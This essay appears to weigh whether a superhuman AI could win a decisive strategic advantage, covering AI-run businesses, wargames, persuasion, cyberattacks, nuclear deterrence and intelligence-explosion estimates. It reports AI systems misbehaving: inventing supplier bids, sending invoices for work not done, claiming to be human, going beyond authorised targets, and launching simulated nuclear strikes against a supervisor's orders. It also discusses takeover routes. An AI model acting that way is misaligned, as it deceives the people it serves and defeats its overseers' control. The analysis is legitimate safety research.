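An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could find strategies that no adviser could explain. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply, many moves ahead. The only full explanation is an enormous tree of possibilities, and the sacrifice works only if the player follows the plan to the end. A company's board would have to trust such a strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think a sensible board would refuse,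 and they see little evidence that such intricate plans work outside games. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman intuition, but they found nothing in the successes of AI up to 2022 to suggest one was coming.

Relying on an adviser raises a similar problem. The human can check that market share rose but not that pursuing it was wise, because by the essay's definition nobody can assess a long-term strategy in advance. The human must therefore take the most important advice partly on trust. The main advantage of keeping a human in charge is that they can abandon the plan after a bad quarter.

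### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman also look at how clever human leaders are. They use data from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men, who took a cognitive test when the army assessed them for service. The table gives each group's average score in standard deviations above the mean. About 16% of people score more than one standard deviation above the mean.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings in kronor |
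|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick and accurate reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of people, about three standard deviations above the mean.

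The test could not have shown that, because its scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Even a group in which everyone got the top mark would average only about two standard deviations above the mean. The executives are still well below that, but boards also choose them for their contacts, ambition and stamina, and few people are exceptional in every way. Their scores also rise with the size of the firm. This could mean that intelligence matters more in larger organisations, or just that large firms have more candidates to choose from.

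These jobs also probably don't differ in their horizons as neatly as the argument requires. A commenter on Barak's blog pointed out that scientists often follow very long programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. Many executives, meanwhile, think mainly about the next quarter.

A more basic problem is that everyone who took the test was human. The small differences between Swedish doctors and executives may be a poor guide to what a mind far outside the human range could do, just as differences in speed between messengers on horseback would have been a poor guide to how the telegraph changed diplomacy. Barak and Edelman would reply that individual brains were never what limited humanity, because people built modern science with roughly the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors, by sharing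 and storing knowledge. That is a good reason to doubt that a lone genius could take over the world, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could, if it has learned from most of what people have written and can run as thousands of copies.

### Small advantages and flexible plans

A planner doesn't have to see ten years ahead to be far ahead after ten years. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions a year that each pay off within weeks, and each one leaves it 0.1% better off than an otherwise identical rival. After ten years and 1,000 decisions, it is larger than the rival by a factor of

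1.001^1000 ≈ 2.7

With only ten such decisions in the decade, the company would be 1% larger. The number of decisions therefore matters as much as the quality of each one. The calculation assumes that the gains compound and no single mistake ruins the company.

None of this requires long-range prediction, so Barak and Edelman's point about the weather doesn't apply. But a rival whose managers use short-term AI could get much the same advantage from each decision. The AI-run company would pull ahead only if the rival's managers were unable or unwilling to leave those decisions to their AI.

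Good strategists also look for plans that work in many futures. A ship's captain can't forecast the weather three weeks ahead, but can still cross an ocean by carrying spare fuel and changing course when the forecast changes. An AI that wanted power could collect money, allies and computers without knowing which it would eventually need. The essay's argument is strong against elaborate plans that depend on predicting every countermove, but much weaker against this kind. However, human politicians already collect money and allies, so it is less clear how much superhuman reasoning would add.

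Another reader on Barak's blog objected that an AI needs to find only one long plan that people can't match, so showing that such plans usually fail isn't enough. The logic is right, but the AI would also have to recognise that plan in advance, which it couldn't do if outcomes were truly unpredictable.

### Whether people with AI help can keep up

Chess casts some doubt on the idea that people with AI tools can compete with AI systems acting alone. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. If the same happened in strategy, a leader who insisted on reviewing every suggestion would only slow the system down. A leader could still hand over whole tasks, such as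 defending a computer network, without giving an AI any long-term goals.

A leader might also trust the wrong adviser. Claude Opus 5 did well in a simulated vending-machine business, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have been pleased with the results and missed the misconduct.

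A system given only short tasks may still go beyond them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result suggests that developers can train models not to do this, at least in a test that OpenAI designed itself. Going out of bounds to finish a task is also very different from plotting for years. But people who rely on short-term AI for protection would still have to check whether their model stays within its authorised tasks.

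### Reinforcement learning since 2022

The essay's most outdated claim is that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. The claim was reasonable in 2022, before the gains in coding and mathematics. OpenAI now lists reinforcement learning among the big bets behind Astra, a general model.

The narrower point about long horizons has held up better, because those gains came mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers still train models mainly on work they can score fairly soon, as Barak and Edelman predicted. But models trained this way now work on a single project for days, so habits such as checking results and revising a plan seem to carry over to longer tasks.

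### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizon measures how much human work a task contains, so it is different from a planning horizon. A 12-hour programming task may not require any predictions.

METR first times skilled people on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

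*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%), and *b* is how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises, and someone with only one attempt at a coup would need high reliability. METR's first figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. These figures give a *b* of about 0.8, and extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of only about 30 seconds. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an accurate measurement would need many more tasks, all of them very short. METR expects horizons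 at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at lower reliability, so today's models should do much better than GPT-5.

The figures also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that, after the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the best models' horizon is about a working week.

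These tasks are a poor substitute for strategy, mainly because they involve no opponents. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. *How to game the METR plot* adds that an earlier version had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, mainly security puzzles and machine-learning work that AI companies train for directly. Naam found that the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

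### Forecasting against the best humans

Forecasting tournaments come closer to Barak and Edelman's main claim, since they test how well reasoning copes with an uncertain future. Organisers usually use the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* scores

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

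The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares language models with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, after an adjustment for question difficulty, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). That is roughly the difference between always giving the right answer a 72% chance and always giving it 68%. From the trend, the institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

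In 2025, professional forecasters still beat the best bots in tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. But a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the site's summer contest that year. Today's models are considerably stronger, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

The questions in the Metaculus contests closed within months. ForecastBench asks about dates from a week to ten years ahead, but by October 2025 only the shorter questions had answers. Results from human forecasters give some idea of where skill stops helping. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In his earlier research, experts' political forecasts approached chance at about five years. So better reasoning clearly helps people forecast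 ten months ahead but may help very little at five years. An AI might be able to forecast somewhat further ahead, but nobody can test this until more of the long questions have answers.

### AI systems that run businesses

Running a business requires both prediction and action, and mistakes accumulate. When Andon Labs' original Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, came out in late 2024, every model failed it. *Andon Labs lance Pion* recounts how the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, emailed the FBI about a supposed financial cybercrime and declared its business metaphysically impossible.

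The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It gives a model $500 to run a business for a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers online, negotiate by email, set prices and pay $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model reaches only about a quarter of that, even though it can stay coherent over thousands of messages.

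Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, criticise the original Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. Their simulation uses fixed rules instead. A model runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. Meanwhile, competitors improve and customers' tastes change.

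Most models went bankrupt in at least some of their runs. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished a run with more than the original $1 million, and they did not do so reliably. Opus 4.8 built up more customers than Fable 5, then became passive and lost all of them. A simple rule-based program with no language model beat every model. Barak and Edelman would predict this for a long, noisy task, where they expect simple rules to do as well as sophisticated reasoning. However, the people who wrote the rules presumably also built the simulated market and knew how it worked, while the models had to discover that.

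Real customers have been harder still. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model called Claudius run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. By late 2025, newer models were running the machine at a profit.

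Andon Labs then gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. After five months it had just over $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000, roughly what the company paid for the AI itself, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. It also wrote an attendance policy and lost track of it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, which it did only after the company prompted it to look for its own rules. A human shopkeeper paying San Francisco rent and wages might also have lost money, but would have been unlikely to lose track of the policy.

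Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done, and another put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours.

In December, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 real businesses that AI models invented and ran, such as a funeral-programme printer. All of them lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they made 12 sales. Claude's five businesses made 11 of those sales but lost an average of about $203 each, while OpenAI's five sold nothing and lost $89 each. The trial lasted 77 hours, according to a machine-written summary, SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026). Most human businesses would also lose money in their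 first three days, so these two experiments are better evidence of poor judgment than of an inability to plan long-term.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version of its vending test, in which several models sell at the same location and can undercut, trade with or deceive one another. In a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. They had averaged about $9,600 and $11,200, respectively, when working alone. A single round proves little, but lower earnings are unsurprising when competitors can also plan.

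## Strategy against rivals who fight back

In the vending contest, rivals could undercut or deceive one another, but they all had to keep running vending machines. Rival states can also refuse to compete on terms that suit the stronger player, change the rules, form coalitions or get their own AI.

Napoleon's enemies used most of these options. He was probably the best general of his time, so in 1812 the Russians retreated for months before giving him the large battle he wanted. In 1813 his enemies agreed that any army facing Napoleon himself would fall back while the others attacked his marshals. They beat him at Leipzig, where they fought together and heavily outnumbered him. By then the Prussians had also copied much of how he organised his army.

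A government facing a superhuman strategist could do similar things. If it suspected that an AI was writing the other side's offers, it could break off the talks or accept only a treaty simple enough for its own staff to check. It could also cut the AI's owner off from banks and chip suppliers, and pool its intelligence with other threatened governments.

An old model of combat gives a rough idea of how much a coalition matters. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, argued in 1916 that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a side's fighting strength is

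*q* × *N*²

where *N* is the number of units and *q* is the effectiveness of each one. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs units nine times as effective just to draw. Real battles fit the formula loosely at best, and a good strategist tries to fight the members of a coalition one at a time. But the square shows why even a very clever state would want to stop its rivals from combining.

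### Judgement in a crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of how language models behave in simulated crises. In each run, one model controlled eight imaginary nations that dealt with one another for 14 turns. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

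All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks were about 7% of the actions chosen by GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. One justification it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because the results may depend on how they worded the instructions.

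Another experiment from 2024, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to respond sensibly to differences between opponents. The problem persisted in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes tests of 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

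Payne's own experiment put three more recent models in charge of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, or 329 turns, including three games in which a model played against itself. The other 18 games ended as follows:

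| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but went further than that once nuclear weapons came into play. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned to ignore its threats. It behaved very differently with a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike on the last one. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack based on the earlier restraint.

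In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes Payne for sometimes glossing over this.

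These figures may reflect the game more than the models. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that escalated may just have been playing well. A real president who used a nuclear weapon to win a province would also have to deal with the deaths it caused, horrified allies and perhaps a revolt at home.

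League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found some support for this explanation. The two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts staged a border crisis between two nuclear states and let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The models avoided war, even after one side got extra nuclear weapons. But telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they don't claim to know the cause.

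Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training text is the cause instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use their weapons. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach a model's training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how human leaders would behave.

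The more important gap for anyone seeking a decisive advantage is that Payne's models played only against one another. The results show that models can bluff and exploit an opponent's habits, but not that they would outwit a foreign ministry. Claude went from unbeaten to a losing record when games had a deadline, which suggests that an advantage can be fragile. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else was happening in the game. A rival who knew about such a habit could prepare for it.

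### Persuasion

The evidence for superhuman persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers ran them for the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

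The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Preparation and experience | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics, and typically about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice during the tournament | 5.6 |
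| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on topics they had helped to choose | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

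In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. Even if a campaign persuaded a tenth of all voters to have one of these conversations, the average opinion in the country would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points several months later. That might decide a very close vote, but it would not give anyone control of a country. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody has measured this yet.

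The experiments also paid participants, and each conversation had only one persuader. In an election, voters can stop reading, and the other parties would have AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out a way around the other parties' AI. If both sides rent their AI from the same few companies, those companies could decide which positions their models will argue well. A company that did this secretly could gain influence over a country without its opponents noticing that they were in a contest.

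A plotter might gain more by persuading a few important people than millions of voters. But a general or a minister has advisers, knows that others want to manipulate them, and would risk prison by cooperating. An experiment with £1 donations can't show how such a person would respond. An AI that had advised the minister well for years might have a much better chance than a stranger in a chat window.

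### Attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks could let an AI spy on a rival government or shut down its power stations without having to persuade anyone. States have attacked one another this way for years and have found it much easier to cause damage than to gain control.

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges in Iran. Most experts believe the United States and Israel were responsible. Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine, but it spread around the world, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage and hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it disabled thousands of satellite modems within hours, but the Ukrainian army kept fighting.

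AI makes attacks cheaper and faster, and many copies of one model could attack thousands of organisations at once, which no human team could do. It also helps defenders, who can search their own software for flaws before anyone else does. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how quickly defenders can fix those flaws. A large software company may fix one in a day, while a water company may use the same vulnerable equipment for ten years.

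The most dangerous attacker would have a model good enough to find flaws that everyone else's models miss. The attacker could quietly break into many networks, wait, and use all its access on one day. But each break-in gives defenders another chance to discover the plan, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole attack without giving it away. The victim can also disconnect machines, restore backups and go back to manual controls. Even a very successful attack might gain only a few days or weeks, so the attacker would need to use that time to do something else, such as invade or disarm the other side.

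### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Disarming the other side is hardest when it has nuclear weapons. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* defines a second-strike capability as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that has one can lose every conventional battle and still destroy its enemy's cities. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues that this limits what even a state with a huge lead in AI could demand. The United States is about 15 times as wealthy as Russia but can't simply impose its will on it.

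To get past that ceiling, a state would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate. In their interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they describe three ways to do this. An attacker could find and destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders need to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

At present an attacker doesn't know where all of a rival's nuclear weapons are and couldn't hit them all in time. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. A surprise attack in peacetime would have the best chance. As Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, most of a country's weapons are then in known places such as silos, ports and garrisons, and only a handful of submarines are at sea. An attacker would have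 to find those submarines and hit everything else before the other side could respond. If the victim had nuclear-armed allies, the attacker might have to disarm them on the same day.

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Light and most radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so searchers rely largely on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI can combine faint readings from many sensors, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. The defender can also use AI to plan quieter routes, design decoys and work out what the searchers can detect. AI should help more with finding missile launchers on land, which satellites can photograph, though their owners can hide them in tunnels or build dummies.

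The attacker also needs near-perfect results, because a single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Small chances of failure add up over many targets. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of five submarines destroys all five 77% of the time. With a 99% chance against each of 100 mobile launchers, it destroys them all only 37% of the time. The attempts would not be independent, though, since one wrong assumption about a sensor could spoil all of them. The attacker could not test that assumption on a real enemy, however good its AI was at planning.

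These replies are strong against a government that values its own cities, but weaker against an AI acting for itself, which might accept a 23% chance of retaliation if its own computers were likely to survive. Deterrence can also fail before anyone has a perfect first strike. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. A frightened government might then allow its officers to launch early, which would make an accidental war more likely without giving anyone an advantage.

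Nuclear weapons also protect a country only against threats serious enough to justify using them. No government would start a nuclear war because a foreign company was buying up its industry or winning over its voters. Nuclear weapons can't stop a coup either, since whoever takes over the government gets the weapons too.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate could act before that happened. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that rivals would disable any AI project that seemed close to giving one country dominance. They argue that such a project threatens other states because its builders could either use a superintelligent AI to dictate terms to everyone else or lose control of it, which may endanger everyone. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after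 the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If they are right, no state could gain a decisive advantage through an open race, because the others would stop it first.

Sabotage could start with secret interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea has nuclear weapons today. Germany never built a bomb, but sabotage was only one of its many problems.

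The stand-off is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. Both conditions are doubtful. A nuclear test shows up on seismographs around the world, but an AI breakthrough may change only a few files inside a building that looks the same as before. Rivals could attack too late because they missed the breakthrough, or attack a harmless project because they misread the signs. A large data centre is easy to find and hard to defend, but its owner could spread the work across many sites or keep copies of the model elsewhere.

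*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but warns that the stand-off would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became resistant to secret sabotage and cyberattacks, because only missile strikes would be left. The threat of a missile strike is hard to believe when the leading country has nuclear weapons. China would risk nuclear war by bombing a data centre in Texas, as would the United States by bombing one in China. A government might take that risk if it were certain that the alternative was permanent defeat, but it would probably have to decide with incomplete intelligence and disputed forecasts.

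Stronger nuclear deterrence makes a leading project harder to stop by force, but also reduces what that project can do to other nuclear powers once it succeeds. A rival would be in the worst position if its missiles still worked but it believed they would soon be useless. It would then have a reason to attack early, and the leader would have an equally good reason to hide its progress or offer guarantees before that point.

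## How fast AI improves and how long a lead lasts

A leading AI project is safest from sabotage if it can turn an ordinary lead into an unbeatable one before its rivals react. The project would have the best chance of doing this if AI began to improve itself very quickly. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He thought the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

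Good was too confident. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that no explosion need follow if improvements get harder to find, or if research has to wait for something else, such as more computer chips. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the opposing forces into one relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

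Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort each further gain takes. If a system does all the research on itself, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows like money at compound interest if recalcitrance stays the same, and faster than that if recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Predicting how fast a system will improve therefore requires measuring both quantities, which economists have recently tried to do.

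### Doublings that get shorter or longer

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, such as better training methods and better data. In their simplest example, the chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings take:

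| Doubling | Papers needed if ideas run out fast | Time | Papers needed if ideas run out slowly | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In the first case, progress fizzles out. In the second, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Real software would stop doubling at some physical limit, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

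The general condition uses a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, and twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Even a fizzle could be dramatic, though. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later one takes about 35% longer, but software still becomes 32 times as good in roughly 300 days.

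Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, the median estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, which is too low for an explosion by this standard. Forethought puts *r* for AI software between 1 and 4, then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year and the researchers in this scenario would not.

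That adjustment may be too small. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses rough figures for OpenAI after 2022, when its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled. Weighting computing at two-thirds of the research effort gives an *r* of about 0.96. But if the chips are fixed, only the remaining third of the effort can grow, and the effective *r* drops to about 0.3. Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn much from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

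Ho and Whitfill have limited trust in all of these estimates, including their own. They would prefer an experiment that gives researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measures how much they discover. The assumption of a fixed number of chips is also artificial, since AI could help design better chips and produce more of them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as two further feedback loops.

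### What the companies' figures show

AI does not yet do all AI research, so the more immediate problem is how much it helps. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure that combines many tests into one number. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort goes with about a 1% improvement in algorithms.
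- **The help from better models.** This is the percentage by which research productivity rises when the index rises by one point.
- **The gain from better algorithms.** A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points.

The loop sustains itself if one round of improvement causes another at least as large. This requires each point on the index to make research about 15% more productive, since 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, through better models, to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, so the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. However, the 9% figure seems to be rising, and the calculation depends on several guesses about how the companies spend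 their money.

The companies' own measures are also rising, but most of them track how much researchers use AI rather than how much they discover. At Anthropic, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put the gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Writing code faster may not speed up research by the same amount, because an experiment can still take a week to finish.

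A more relevant measure is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, although OpenAI found a much smaller change at its own laboratory. Neither result shows that the feedback loop sustains itself, because both companies were also buying more chips.

A self-sustaining loop could also be narrow. To keep it going, AI only has to be good at improving algorithms, and a computer can check much of that work. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a case in which this skill improves rapidly but the abilities that matter to the wider economy do not. A company could therefore have an AI that is exceptional at programming but not at diplomacy. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts". If training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can never more than double.

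### Sudden or gradual

Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, in which one project's AI goes from unimpressive to overwhelming before anyone can respond. People who share his view often cite human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same design, yet only humans have built nuclear weapons or gone to the Moon. If a fairly small change in design made that much difference, somebody might stumble on a similar change in AI, and forecasts based on steady growth in computing power would be useless.

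Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, whereas companies work hard to improve any AI ability that makes money. He therefore expects several companies to have a weaker but still valuable version of each ability before a stronger one appears. Hanson's view that progress comes from many small tools rather than one final invention leads to a similar conclusion. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about what a superintelligent AI could do than about what the world will look like just before one exists.

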